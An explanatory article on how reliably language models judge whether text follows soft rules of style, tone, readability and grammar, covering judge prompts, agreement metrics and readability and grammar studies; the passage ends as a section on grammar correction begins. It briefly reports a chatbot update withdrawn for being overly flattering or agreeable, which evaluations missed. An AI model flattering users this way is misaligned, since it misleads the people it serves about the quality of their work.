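# How reliably language models judge whether text follows rules of style and tone

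## Soft rules and how a model is asked to check them

Companies that build chatbots write rules for how the chatbots should sound, such as using plain language or encouraging people without flattering them. A chatbot produces far more text than anyone can read, so developers often give each reply and a rule to a second language model, which decides whether the reply follows the rule. Researchers call this "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM stands for large language model) and call the second model a judge. How reliable the judge's decisions are depends a good deal on the kind of rule.

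Suppose a user pastes in a job application letter and asks whether it is ready to send. The chatbot answers:

> Great question, and what a well-written letter! I would leverage the second paragraph to foreground your competencies, and cut the opening, which repeats your CV.

The developer has set three rules: use at most 25 words, use plain language, and be warm but not flattering.

A short program can check the word limit. If it splits the text at spaces, it counts 25 words and passes the reply. A program that also splits at hyphens counts "well-written" as two words, gets 26 and fails the reply. Someone has to decide what counts as a word, but the limit is still a hard rule because, after that one decision, the program gives everyone the same answer.

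A program can only partly check whether a text uses "plain language". A list of banned words would catch "leverage", and a readability formula, which estimates difficulty from the length of words and sentences, would rate a text as harder for using "competencies". But a recruiter uses "competencies" every day, and a reply with short words and short sentences can still be confusing.

No program of this kind can settle whether a reply is "warm but not flattering". When OpenAI made its GPT-5 model friendlier in August 2025, it promised "small, genuine touches like 'Good question' or 'Great start,' not flattery", as quoted in BGR's *AI Personality Changes*. By that standard "Great question" is warmth, though plenty of users would call it flattery. The company had reason to care about the difference, because that spring it had withdrawn an update to an earlier model that was "overly flattering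 or agreeable", in the words of OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. According to Lambert's lecture *An Introduction to Character Training*, neither the company's offline evaluations nor its A/B tests, which compare versions on live users, had caught the problem.

Such a rule is soft partly because it is a matter of degree. One kind word is fine and five are too many, but the rule does not set a limit between them. Judging a phrase also takes context. "What a well-written letter" is fair comment if the letter is good and flattery if it is bad, so a judge that sees only the reply cannot know which it is. The rest of the reply also counts, so *LsrIF* (2026), a project on training models to follow instructions, tells its human labellers to judge tone and style by the whole response, not a single word or phrase. Two people who have read the same letter and reply may still disagree because they mean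 different things by "flattering", and more reading will not resolve that disagreement.

Researchers who train models to follow instructions make the same distinction in similar terms. *IFDECORATOR* (2025) defines hard constraints as yes-or-no requirements that a program can check, such as exactly 100 words or three bullet points, and soft constraints as open-ended ones that need human judgment, such as an emotional tone. In practice, the two categories overlap. *SEIF* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2026) lists 25 types of soft constraint and 24 of hard constraint for its training data, and limits on the number of words, sentences and paragraphs appear in both lists. *The Stability Trap* (Shergadwala, 2026), a study of judges that audit human-resources software, adds a middle group of rules that have a right answer but need a reader to find it, such as "use the active voice". The study classifies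 "avoids absolute terms" as subjective, although the instruction for that rule names "always" and "never", which a program could search for.

How a rule is checked depends on whether it is soft. One option is to leave soft rules out. In *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026), a model extracts the rules from each prompt and writes one Python function for each, with instructions to ignore tone, style, mood and humour. The resulting checks are clear-cut but cover less than the user asked for. The more common option is to split the checking, as in *Replay Failures as Successes* (2025), where code checks length and format and a judge model checks style and coherence.

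### Four ways to put the question

The simplest task for a judge is a verdict on one rule. A prompt for it might run as follows, with the user's message and the chatbot's reply pasted underneath:

> You will see a user's message, a chatbot's reply and one rule. Decide whether the reply as a whole breaks the rule. Consider only this rule, not whether the reply is correct or helpful. The rule is "Be warm but not flattering." Give your reason in one sentence, then finish with one word, VIOLATION or OK.

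The prompt limits the judge to one rule so that it doesn't fail a warm reply for giving poor advice. It also requires the reason before the verdict, which is common practice. The judge that Ren and colleagues use must analyse the constraint and then print a 1 or a 0, and Shergadwala's judges return a justification followed by a yes or no. The prompt does not define what counts as flattering. A developer can add a definition and some worked examples, and each addition makes the rule a little less soft by settling cases in advance. But the examples have to fit the rule. Ren and colleagues give their judge nine, all about things one can count or search for, such as commas, paragraphs and the number of characters in a story, so none of them shows the judge what a breach of tone looks like.

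Verdicts on single rules are easy to combine into an overall score. If there are $K$ rules, and $s_k$ is 1 when a reply obeys rule $k$ and 0 when it does not, the reply's score is the share of rules it obeys, $\frac{1}{K}\sum_k s_k$. A reply that breaks one of our three rules scores 0.67, whether it runs one word over the limit or flatters the user heavily.

A model can also be asked for a score, which suits rules that a text can follow to different degrees. In *PHASE-Tree* (2026), a study of role-playing chatbots, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 grades how well a reply fits a character's written profile. A reply gets a 2 if it shows at most one trait from the profile, a 3 if it shows two or more that do not fit together, and a 4 if it combines several coherently and contradicts nothing in the profile. This scale records more than a yes or no would, but whether traits fit together is itself a soft question,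 and anyone who wants to count violations must still choose a cut-off. Checks on such scores can be too easy. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), two people compared pairs of texts in which the judge had scored one below 20 and the other above 70 for a trait. For the trait "evil", one person agreed with the judge on 28 of 30 pairs and the other on 29. This supports the judge's scores at the ends of the scale, but most doubtful replies fall in the middle.

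A judge can also compare two replies to the same request and pick, for example, the more flattering one. It then doesn't have to decide how much flattery breaks the rule, but its choice doesn't show whether either reply is acceptable, because both may be too flattering. *VerIF* (2025) used a benchmark of this kind, with two common types of soft constraint (style and content) and three of hard constraint, to compare checking by code with checking by a language model. Code did better on the hard constraints and the model did better on the soft ones, from which *VerIF* concludes that soft constraints "can be reliably verified by advanced LLMs". The result supports using code for hard constraints and models for soft ones. It is weaker evidence that models are reliable, because code checks style poorly and a model can outperform it without being reliable. A model that can pick the better of two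 replies may also miss a violation when it sees only one.

Finally, a judge can mark the offending words. For our reply it might copy out "what a well-written letter", and the developer could then see whether the complaint is fair. This works better when the fault is in a particular phrase than when it is spread over the whole reply. There is also some evidence that judges choose different words from run to run. Shergadwala's judges had to justify their verdicts, and when asked whether a career statement was action-oriented, their most common justification accounted for only about 35% of repeated runs. A judge might cite "transform" on one run and "lead" on another to support the same answer.

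### Why character training leans on judges

Character training aims to give a model stable traits and a consistent manner. Anthropic's *Claude's Character* (2024) describes an early version. Researchers wrote a list of traits, and the company's model, Claude, then wrote user messages relevant to a trait, wrote several replies to each, and ranked the replies by how well they fitted the traits. The rankings trained a preference model, which learns which replies to favour. This process used no human feedback, although researchers checked closely how each trait changed the model's behaviour. Ranking replies by fit with "curious" or "open-minded" means judging them against a soft rule, and Anthropic still relies on this method. Its January 2026 post introducing a new constitution for Claude lists rankings of possible responses among the training data that Claude makes from the document. At OpenAI,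 Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, attach to each training example a description, written for one trait at a time, of what a good reply does and which failures it avoids. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) presents the first open version of character training and emphasises manner over content. Its models all decline to help a user buy steroids, one sarcastically and another tenderly. To measure the result, the researchers have a judge model name the trait shown in each of 25,000 replies. This was probably the only practical choice, since no program can measure tenderness and few teams can afford to have people read 25,000 replies for every version of a model. But when judges both rank the training data and score the finished model, a mistake they share can affect both steps,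 and the score will not reveal it. Lambert describes character training as largely unexplored in the public literature as of mid-2026.

### Scoring the judge

To find out how good a judge is, one needs texts that people have already judged. The human verdict on each text is its reference label. Suppose people have read 100 replies and found that 10 of them break the rule against flattery, and that a judge, reading the same 100, flags 15. The numbers are invented:

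| | Judge flags it | Judge passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People say violation | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| People say compliant | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| Total | 15 | 85 | 100 |

Prevalence is the share of all texts that really violate the rule, here 10%. The detection rate, also called sensitivity or recall, is the share of real violations that the judge flags, here 6 of 10, or 60%. The false alarm rate is the share of compliant texts that the judge wrongly flags, here 9 of 90, or 10%. Specificity is one minus the false alarm rate. Precision is the share of flagged texts that really are violations, here 6 of 15, or 40%, so a person reviewing the flagged texts would find that most of them are compliant. A lenient judge tends to pass texts that people would fail, as this one did with four replies. It still flagged more replies than people did, 15 against 10, so a developer who counted flags would overstate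 the amount of flattery by half. The developer could correct this error by using the detection and false alarm rates, if they are known.

Precision depends on how common violations are. If the same judge, with the same detection and false alarm rates, checks 100 replies of which 50 are violations, it flags 30 violations and 5 compliant replies. Its precision rises from 40% to 86%, although the judge is no better than before. Test sets often contain a higher share of violations than ordinary use does, so precision measured on a test set can overstate precision in ordinary use.

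Accuracy, the share of verdicts that match the reference labels, is 87% for this judge. Now take a judge that flags nothing at all. It gets the 90 compliant replies right and the 10 violations wrong, which gives an accuracy of 90%. The useless judge wins. The other common measures exist largely to prevent this, with uneven success:

| Measure | Judge that flags 15 | Judge that flags nothing |
|---|---|---|
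| Accuracy | 87% | 90% |
| Detection rate | 60% | 0% |
| False alarm rate | 10% | 0% |
| Precision | 40% | undefined |
| F1 on violations | 0.48 | 0 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.70 | 0.47 |
| MCC | 0.42 | 0 (by convention) |
| Kappa | 0.41 | 0 |
| AC1 | 0.83 | 0.89 |

F1 combines precision and recall for one label. It is twice the number of correct flags, divided by the sum of that doubled number and the errors of both kinds, which here gives $12/(12+9+4)=0.48$. It does not count the 81 replies that the judge rightly passed. The F1 for the label "compliant", computed the same way, is 0.93, and the average of the two, called macro-F1, is 0.70. Macro-F1 gives the rare label as much weight as the common one.

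The Matthews correlation, or MCC, uses all four cells of the table. Write TP for the violations flagged (6), FN for the violations missed (4), FP for the false alarms (9) and TN for the compliant replies passed (81):

$$\text{MCC}=\frac{TP\cdot TN-FP\cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

This is $(486-36)/1071$, or 0.42. A perfect judge scores 1 and a judge whose flags are unrelated to the labels scores 0, however unbalanced the labels are. For the judge that flags nothing, the formula gives 0/0, which by the usual convention counts as 0.

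Kappa starts from raw agreement and takes out what chance would produce:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, 0.87, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if people and the judge assigned labels at random in the proportions they actually used. People labeled 10% of the replies as violations and the judge labeled 15%, so they would agree by chance on $0.10\times0.15+0.90\times0.85=0.78$ of the replies, and kappa is $0.09/0.22$, or 0.41. For the judge that flags nothing, the expected agreement is $0.10\times0+0.90\times1=0.90$, the same as the observed agreement, so kappa is 0.

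Kappa has a known weakness: when one label is rare, expected agreement is so high that a few disagreements lower kappa sharply. Shergadwala saw this when comparing repeated verdicts from the same judges. On one question the verdicts agreed 99.80% of the time, but kappa (in Fleiss's version, which handles more than two sets of verdicts) was 0.523, which researchers usually read as moderate. AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently, was 0.996. With two labels, AC1 uses $p_e=2q(1-q)$, where $q$ is the average share of "violation" verdicts. In our table $q$ is 0.125, so $p_e$ is about 0.22 and AC1 is 0.83.

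That fix is sensible for measuring whether verdicts repeat, but risky for testing whether a judge can find violations. The judge that flags nothing gets an AC1 of 0.89, higher than the judge that finds six of the ten violations. A high AC1 on a rule that people rarely break therefore means little without the detection rate.

Researchers disagree about which single number to trust. In *Balanced Accuracy*, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) argue for the average of the detection rate and the specificity, which is 0.75 for our judge and 0.50 for the one that flags nothing. Neither rate depends on how common violations are. They describe two judges tested on 1,000 texts, of which 8.3% were violations. The first caught 76% of the violations with a specificity of 0.85, and the second caught 57% with a specificity of 0.92. The second judge scored higher on accuracy, F1 and macro-F1, but the first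 had the higher balanced accuracy, at 0.81 against 0.75. The first is the better choice for comparing how often different models misbehave, which is the purpose Collot and colleagues have in mind. Someone who must read every flagged text might reasonably prefer the second, because 41% of its flags were right, compared with 32% for the first.

Collot and colleagues also reject kappa for choosing a judge because, they argue, it measures agreement between two raters, and correcting for chance is irrelevant once the truth is known. That is surely right for a word limit but less clear for flattery, where the reference label is one more reader's opinion and two careful readers may disagree. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) instead make kappa their main measure in *Reliability without Validity*. They tested 21 judge models on MT-Bench, a set of paired chatbot replies with human preferences. The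 model with the highest kappa matched the human choice 85% of the time, but its kappa was only 0.51, and every model showed a gap of at least 33 percentage points between raw agreement and kappa. An agreement rate of 85% is clearly less impressive than it sounds, though chance probably does not explain the whole gap. The raw figure leaves out pairs that people called a tie, and if the labels are as balanced as they are said to be, correcting for chance alone would not lower 0.85 to 0.51.

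### Consistent and right

All of these measures compare a judge with people. A cheaper test is to run the same prompt on the same text several times and see whether the judge's verdict changes. If it does, at least one of the verdicts is wrong, so the judge is not fully reliable. But consistent verdicts do not show that a judge is reliable, because a judge that never flags anything is also perfectly consistent.

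A judge that always chose whichever reply came first would give the same verdict every time if the order stayed the same, even though its verdicts had nothing to do with tone. Real judges can come close to this. Norman and colleagues found that two models, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, almost always repeated their verdicts on pairs of replies (agreement was above 0.95 on a scale where 1 is perfect) but leaned noticeably towards a reply because of its place in the prompt. With the order of each pair balanced, a fair judge should pick the first position about half the time. Qwen 3 8B was 19 percentage points away from that and Gemini 2.5 Flash more than 12.

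The same caution applies to Shergadwala's figures. Four judge models, each with its randomness setting at zero, repeated their yes-or-no verdicts on subjective rules such as "constructive tone" more than 99.9% of the time. This means another run will probably return the same verdict, but not that the verdict is correct. Shergadwala asks whether the judges were considering the rule at all or finding reasons for a default "yes". The same doubt arises with the study's word limits, where the right answer is easy to check. The judges nearly always repeated their verdict on whether a text kept within 200 words, but the word count they gave as the reason kept changing, and the most common count appeared in only about 19% of runs. Taking the majority verdict over more runs would smooth out the rare changes in verdict but would not correct any consistent bias.

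## Readability ratings compared with human readers

Human verdicts on soft rules are scarce, except on ease of reading, which researchers have been trying to score for about a century. They have produced formulas that a program can compute, thousands of texts that people have rated or assigned to school grades, and recordings of readers' eye movements. Researchers can therefore compare a language model's verdict that a text is plain with readers' ratings, their eye movements, and a simple syllable count, but they can't make all of these comparisons for a verdict on flattery.

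The best-known formula is the Flesch-Kincaid grade level:

$$\text{grade}=0.39\times\frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}}+11.8\times\frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}}-15.59$$

The result is a US school grade. According to *Eye Tracking Based Cognitive Evaluation of Automatic Readability Assessment Methods* (Gruteke Klein, Frenkel and colleagues, 2026), it is the grade at which half the people tested scored at least 35% on a cloze test, in which readers fill in words missing from a passage.

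A trimmed version of the chatbot's advice about the job letter is "Leverage the second paragraph to foreground your competencies." It has 8 words and 17 syllables, so its grade is $0.39\times8+11.8\times17/8-15.59$, or 12.6, which is the end of high school. "Use the second paragraph to show your skills" also has 8 words but only 11 syllables, and its grade is 3.8. This ranking matches common sense. But "The tort claim is moot if the writ is void" has ten words of one syllable each, so its grade is 0.1, by far the easiest of the three, even though most adults could not explain what it means.

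The Flesch-Kincaid formula can also rate a text as hard when readers find it easy. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cachola, Khashabi and Dredze, 2025) describes a summary of research on a breath test for lung damage. Readers gave it 4.05 out of 5 for reading ease, but its Flesch-Kincaid grade was 13.9, which is college level. The summary uses the term "acute respiratory distress syndrome" and immediately explains that this is a very serious lung disease. The formula counts the syllables in the term but can't measure how much the explanation helps.

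### What readers say is easy

A language model can recognise an explanation, so it ought to do better. Cachola and colleagues tested this on 60 summaries of 10 scientific papers. Each paper had two summaries by experts and four by GPT-3, an early language model. Crowd workers in an earlier project had rated the summaries for reading ease from 1 to 5, and each summary's average rating was used as its reference label. The raters were fairly lenient, giving a 4 or a 5 two thirds of the time.

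The study compared these averages with scores from eight formulas and five open models. The figures below are Pearson correlations, which are 1 when two sets of scores rise together in a straight line and 0 when they have no such relation.

| Formula | Correlation with readers | Model | Correlation with readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dale-Chall | 0.37 | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.56 |
| Coleman-Liau | 0.36 | Mixtral 7B | 0.54 |
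| Flesch Reading Ease | 0.29 | Gemma 7B | 0.54 |
| Gunning Fog | 0.21 | Mistral 7B | 0.52 |
| Flesch-Kincaid | 0.16 | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 |
| Spache | 0.13 | | |
| Automated Readability Index | 0.10 | | |
| Linsear Write | −0.06 | | |

Flesch-Kincaid was the most widely used measure in the study's survey of 18 papers, but a straight-line fit to its scores accounts for under 3% of the variation in readers' ratings, compared with 31% for the best model (these shares are squared correlations). The models clearly did better, but even the best one left most of the variation unexplained. With only 60 texts, its lead over Dale-Chall and Coleman-Liau could be due to chance (p = 0.14 and 0.13), though its lead over Flesch-Kincaid probably is not (p = 0.02).

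The study also tried three prompts. The first asked only for a score, and the models sometimes responded by trying to calculate a Flesch-Kincaid grade. The second therefore told them to ignore formulas and use their own judgment. The third added guidelines on science communication from the American Society for Cell Biology. The average correlation was 0.50 with the guidelines and 0.52 with each of the other prompts. Gemma's correlation fell from 0.55 with the simple prompt to 0.33 with the guidelines, below the best formula. Cachola and colleagues think the models relied too heavily on the guidelines and lowered a text's score whenever it missed one. That would be a problem because one guideline is to stress the importance of public support for research, which doesn't make a text easier to read. A developer who pastes a whole style guide into a judge's prompt runs the same risk.

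*Readability Reconsidered*, by Belem, Glenn and colleagues (2025), covers more kinds of text but only one judge model, Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers asked it to label each text elementary, high school or graduate, then to do the same after seeing five examples, and then to give a score up to 100. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau. If there are no ties, tau is the share of pairs of texts that the judge and the reference labels put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. A tau of 0.73 would then mean the same order for 86.5% of pairs, and 0.43 would mean 71.5%. The table leaves out minus signs, which only reflect whether a scale runs from easy to hard or the reverse.

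| Texts | Number | Three labels | Labels with examples | Score up to 100 | Best formula or simple count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of scientific papers | 180 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.37 |
| Literary and factual excerpts | 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4's answers to "why" questions | 897 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| "Why" answers chosen by people | 117 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.59 |
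| School science lessons | 2,295 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.48 |

The judge did worst on GPT-4's answers. With examples in the prompt it scored 0.43 there, while counting the syllables in each answer scored 0.47. Length predicted the human ratings well in this collection because people tended to see GPT-4's longer explanations as more advanced. The examples lowered agreement on both sets of "why" answers, even though they came from the instructions given to the annotators of those answers. On the school lessons, 81% of the judge's scores on the 100-point scale fell on just three values. The judge marked texts down for numbers and names, such as "The Barber of Seville", when it gave a score, but reacted more to scientific terms and equations when it chose a label.

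These correlations may overstate how well the judge assesses style. Belem and colleagues reviewed the reasons people gave for their labels on 90 of GPT-4's answers. People cited word choice most often, but they also called a text advanced because its subject belongs in a college chemistry course, or elementary because it used the kind of example one would give a toddler. For the school lessons, the label is the grade the lesson was written for. Part of a judge's correlation can therefore come from the subject alone, for example if it rates a text on photosynthesis as more advanced than one on the weather. That doesn't help enforce a plain-language rule, since the user chooses the subject and the rule covers only how the chatbot explains it.

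Formulas are also harder to beat than these two studies suggest. *Zero-shot Large Language Models for Automatic Readability Assessment* (Grossman and Chen, 2026) tested ten open models on 14 collections in several languages. It first used an earlier prompting method that had beaten the formulas on one English collection. On the 14 collections, this method beat the best formula only six times, and the averages were practically equal (0.595 for the models and 0.599 for the formulas). The comparison favored the formulas, because it used whichever one did best on each collection. Better prompting and scoring improved the models' results on 13 of the 14. Combining the model's score with a formula's raised the average to 0.74 and beat the formulas on all 14. This gain suggests that models and formulas make different mistakes, so a developer who already uses a model as a judge may still want to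 add a formula.

Average sentence length sometimes ranks texts by reading difficulty better than a language model does. In *Assessing Readability with LLMs*, Thieffry and Martinc (2026) tested five open models on four collections and ran the best set-up on all the texts. That set-up ranked Slovene textbooks far better than any formula did (a rank correlation of 0.75 against 0.44) and did somewhat better on English texts for children of different ages. But on Newsela, a collection of news articles that writers have adapted for different school grades, average sentence length alone reached 0.95 and the model 0.79. This result is partly an artefact, because Newsela's writers shorten sentences when they adapt an article, so sentence length is nearly enough to identify the grade. Sentence length also outperformed the model, by a smaller margin, on a collection of simplified news lessons.

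### What readers' eyes do

Gruteke Klein and colleagues controlled for subject by comparing original and simplified versions of the same paragraphs. They used 162 paragraphs from 30 *Guardian* articles that language teachers had rewritten in simpler English. They tracked the eye movements of 638 adults, 360 of them native English speakers, who read some paragraphs in the original version and others in the simpler one. About 106 people read each version of each paragraph. The researchers recorded how long readers' eyes rested on each word, how many words they skipped and how often they looked back. When a text is easy, people's eyes rest on words for less time, and they skip more words and look back less often.

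For each paragraph, the researchers calculated how much easier the simpler version was to read, first by these measures and then by each of 20 scoring methods. The methods included six formulas, two commercial products and six language models, among them GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. The more the rewriting helped readers, the larger the improvement a good method should show.

Most of the methods did poorly. The correlations were low for formulas and language models alike, many were statistically indistinguishable from zero, and newer methods were no better than older ones as a group. The length of words and how common they are generally did as well or better. The best predictor overall was surprisal, which measures how unexpected a word is after the words before it:

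$$\text{surprisal}(w)=-\log_2 p(w\mid\text{preceding words})$$

A word with a probability of one in two has a surprisal of 1, and one with a probability of one in eight has a surprisal of 3. The study took its word probabilities from Pythia 70M, a tiny model by current standards. These probabilities predicted reading ease better than GPT-5's rating of the text did.

The researchers also ran the comparison without holding the subject fixed, and most of the methods looked better, especially the formulas. So some of the methods' usual success comes from telling hard subjects from easy ones.

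GPT-5 may still be able to tell plain English from difficult English, because the test measures how well it judges the amount by which each paragraph became easier. A judge that rated every simpler version about one grade below its original would be right about the direction nearly every time, yet the correlation between its ratings and the size of the improvement could be close to zero. The improvements were also small, averaging 12 milliseconds per word for native speakers and 32 for the others. Reading faster also doesn't necessarily mean understanding more. Gruteke Klein and colleagues cite several studies in which native speakers read simpler versions more easily but answered questions about them hardly any better.

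Still, the result matters to a developer checking whether a new version of a chatbot writes more plainly than the old one. Both versions answer the same questions, so they differ in wording but not in subject, much as in the eye-tracking study. A judge may well pick out the plainer version, but its scores are a poor guide to how much the plainer wording helps readers.

### Ranking texts and setting a pass mark

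A developer enforcing "use plain language" has to decide whether each reply passes, and a correlation cannot show whether the judge puts the pass mark in the right place. Adding three points to every score a judge gives leaves its correlation with people exactly as it was. Suppose people and two judges rate five replies for plainness from 1 to 10, and a reply needs a 6 to pass. The numbers are invented:

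| Reply | People | Generous judge | Uneven judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| B | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| C | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| D | 6 | 9 | 7 |
| E | 7 | 10 | 6 |

People fail replies A, B and C. The generous judge ranks the replies in the same order as people do and has a correlation of 1 with them, but it fails only A, so it detects one of the three failures. The uneven judge reverses A and B, and also D and E, and its correlation is only 0.78, but it passes and fails the same replies as people do.

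A developer who notices that the generous judge is too lenient can easily fix it by raising its pass mark from 6 to 9, which makes all five verdicts correct. Noticing the problem requires human verdicts on some replies, preferably ones near the pass mark. A high correlation in a published study can't replace those verdicts, especially if the study's texts ranged from children's science to research abstracts, because a judge can put such different texts in roughly the right order and still be bad at judging replies near the pass mark.

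Language models can rank texts accurately by difficulty and still assign them the wrong grades. Thieffry and Martinc asked Google's Gemma 3 27B to assign Newsela articles to one of 11 school grades. Its rank correlation with the true grades was 0.81, as high as almost any correlation in the studies above, but its F1 for naming the right grade, averaged over the grades, was 0.014. Picking grades at random would have scored about 0.09, so the model must have been shifting its grades up or down, or crowding them into a few levels. Naming one grade out of 11 is harder than deciding between pass and fail, but a shift of that sort would also cause errors in pass-or-fail judgments.

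Examples in the prompt help models name the exact level more than they help them rank texts. When the prompt included one sample text for each grade, Gemma's F1 rose to 0.075 while its rank correlation stayed at 0.80. Across all the models and collections, ranking stopped improving after one example per level, but the share of exactly correct levels kept rising with two and three. Models trained to reason before they answer did better at both tasks. Asking the other models to write an analysis before giving a score barely improved ranking and slightly worsened agreement on the level. Developers commonly ask a judge for its reason before its verdict. This may help them check the verdict, but on this evidence it does not make an ordinary model more accurate.

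The same problem occurs with conciseness. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, a 2026 study of legal reasoning about European Court of Human Rights cases, three current models and three people scored texts for conciseness from 1 to 5. The models' rank correlations with the people were weak and similar, from 0.23 to 0.28. But Claude Opus 4.7 scored the texts 0.54 points lower than people did on average, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored them 0.44 points higher, and GPT-5.5's average was almost the same as the people's. With the same pass mark, Claude would fail many texts that DeepSeek passed, which the correlations don't show. The correlations may be low partly because the texts did not differ much. The people's scores were within a point of each other 91% of the time, but their agreement beyond chance was only 0.11.

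Adding a second model as a judge doesn't reliably reveal that the first scores higher or lower than people do, because both may differ from people in the same direction. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), which is not about readability, reports that, on average, Llama 3 8B scored answers 23 points higher than people did and Qwen 2.5 7B scored them 9.5 points higher. The two models' scores correlated at 0.53 with each other but only at 0.28 and 0.34 with people's.

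### Easy for whom

The right pass mark for a judge's readability score depends on who will read the text, so somebody has to specify the readers. The prompts from *Evaluating the Evaluators* rate each text on a scale from needing expert knowledge to being readable by the general population. *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act* (2026) applies them almost unchanged to abstracts from NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. A score of 2 would be a serious fault in a leaflet for patients but may be acceptable in an abstract for specialists.

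Written rules could help by specifying what a given audience needs, but few exist. *ReLay* (2026), a study of plain-language health summaries, cites a finding that only 5.1% of leading health journals give authors written instructions for such summaries, and that those instructions vary considerably. *A Multilingual Human Annotated Corpus of Original and Easy-to-Read Texts* (2026) reports a lack of official guidelines and standard definitions for easy-to-read writing. The project hired experts who had simplified texts for years, but they found it hard to explain what they were doing because much of their skill was tacit. Some rules do exist as automatic checks. *Profiling German Text Simplification with Interpretable Model-Fingerprints* (2026) lists checks from LanguageTool, a grammar and style checker, including one for "one idea per sentence", though applying that rule requires deciding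 what counts as one idea.

Naming the audience is simpler than writing rules, and judges seem fairly good at telling which audience a text is meant for. In *S³-Bench* (2026), a test of voice assistants for science, four people read 400 conversations and inferred the user's academic level from how the assistant adapted its replies. A judge model agreed with each person 79% to 83% of the time, and when it disagreed, it was usually only one level off. *Who Are You Explaining To?* (2026) had three judges match explanations of a medical prediction system to their intended audiences, and all three got every one right. The study attributes this partly to the task being fairly simple. A judge can identify a text meant for patients from signs such as the absence of statistics, but patients might still find the text hard to follow.

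## Grammar checking on sentences with known errors

Grammar allows a stricter test than readability. Experts can write some sentences that contain an error and some that do not, and researchers can then count how many of each a model flags. The readability studies could not count a judge's misses and false alarms because they relied on average reader ratings, which don't show which texts break a rule. Grammar is also the most thoroughly codified kind of rule about wording. Many languages have an academy or a government body that settles disputes about grammar, but no such body exists for flattery. Grammar tests therefore show how well models apply a rule about wording when people largely agree on what it requires.

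### Sentences written to fool models

Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026), in *M-GATE*, tested 53 models this way in 30 languages, from English and Chinese to Fijian and Dzongkha. Three professional linguists per language wrote the sentences. Every error had to be indisputable under the language's official rules, so the linguists left out matters of style, contested usage and very recent reforms. One Finnish example, meaning "We were supposed to go to Thailand", uses "Thaimaaseen" where standard Finnish requires "Thaimaahan".

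The linguists wrote sentences intended to trick the models. As they wrote, a web app tested each sentence on five mid-range models and showed which ones misjudged it. A sentence qualified only if at least two models misjudged it. The linguists were paid only for sentences that qualified, which gave them a reason to submit doubtful ones. The other two linguists for the language therefore reviewed each sentence, and between them they rejected about one in six. From the rest, the researchers took mainly the hardest 50 faulty and hardest 50 correct sentences in each language. They showed these to the models one at a time, asked whether there were "any grammar or spelling issues", and required a one-word answer.

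Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5 did best, but each had a Matthews correlation of only 0.36 and was right about 68% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Even with each model at its best setting, 29 of the 53 scored at or below chance. The average model flagged 44% of the faulty sentences and 46% of the correct ones, so its flags did not help distinguish between them.

A model can score below chance because the sentences were chosen for the test after some models misjudged them, and a model with similar tendencies will misjudge them more often than chance. The more of the five models had misjudged a sentence, the worse other models did on it. The median correlation was 0.19 on sentences that two of the five had misjudged, zero on those that three had misjudged, and −0.35 on those that four or five had misjudged.

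These scores are therefore not error rates for everyday writing. For comparison, Burkert and colleagues gave five models 541 sentences that the linguists had approved but the researchers had not selected:

| Model | Correlation on the test | Correlation on unselected sentences |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.16 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | 0.18 | 0.90 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.30 | 0.91 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.36 | 0.89 |
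| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.36 | 0.94 |

The second set includes only sentences that at most one of the five models had misjudged, which tilts it towards easy ones. The researchers' description of it as typical errors with no adversarial selection is therefore a little generous. Performance on everyday writing is probably closer to the right-hand column, but neither column measures it.

Even models with the right-hand scores would raise many false alarms in ordinary text, where most sentences are correct. If a model misses errors and raises false alarms at the same rate, a correlation of 0.94 on a balanced set means that both rates are 3%, and 0.68 means that both are 16%. In text where one sentence in 20 contains an error, about 63% of the flags would be right at a correlation of 0.94, but only about 22% at 0.68.

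The English sentences test points that a style guide might also cover, such as the subjunctive ("it is important that he go"), agreement with collective nouns, and dangling modifiers. GLM 5.2 scored 0.38 on them and GPT-5.5 scored 0.16 without its reasoning mode, while GPT-5.4 scored −0.21 and Qwen3 235B scored −0.56. With only 100 sentences per language, each score could easily be off by 0.2. These scores come from runs with the models' randomness set to zero where possible. At the models' default settings, the best and worst of three runs on the same 100 sentences typically differed by 22 percentage points in accuracy, about twice what sampling noise would produce.

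Most models did better when they were allowed to reason before answering. GPT-5.5's score rose from −0.07 to 0.18 across all the languages, but Grok 4.20's fell from 0.20 to about zero.

Burkert and colleagues emphasise that models tend to accept errors, but across all the models, missed errors outnumbered false alarms by only about 1.2 to one. The two leading models showed the opposite pattern. Gemini 3.1 Pro missed 22% of the faulty sentences and flagged 42% of the correct ones, while Claude Fable 5 missed 28% and flagged 38%. The researchers argue that their selection of sentences did not cause the overall tendency, because linguists in most languages had more trouble finding correct sentences that models wrongly flagged than faulty sentences that models accepted. But it may be easier to hide a small error in a sentence than to make a correct sentence look wrong. The sentences that had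 fooled four or five models were also disproportionately faulty, which made the faulty half of the test harder. The result is therefore weak evidence that models are lenient judges in general.

### Models asked to correct a text

Researchers who ask models to correct grammar usually complain of overcorrection, meaning that the models replace words that were fine and reword sentences that had no error.

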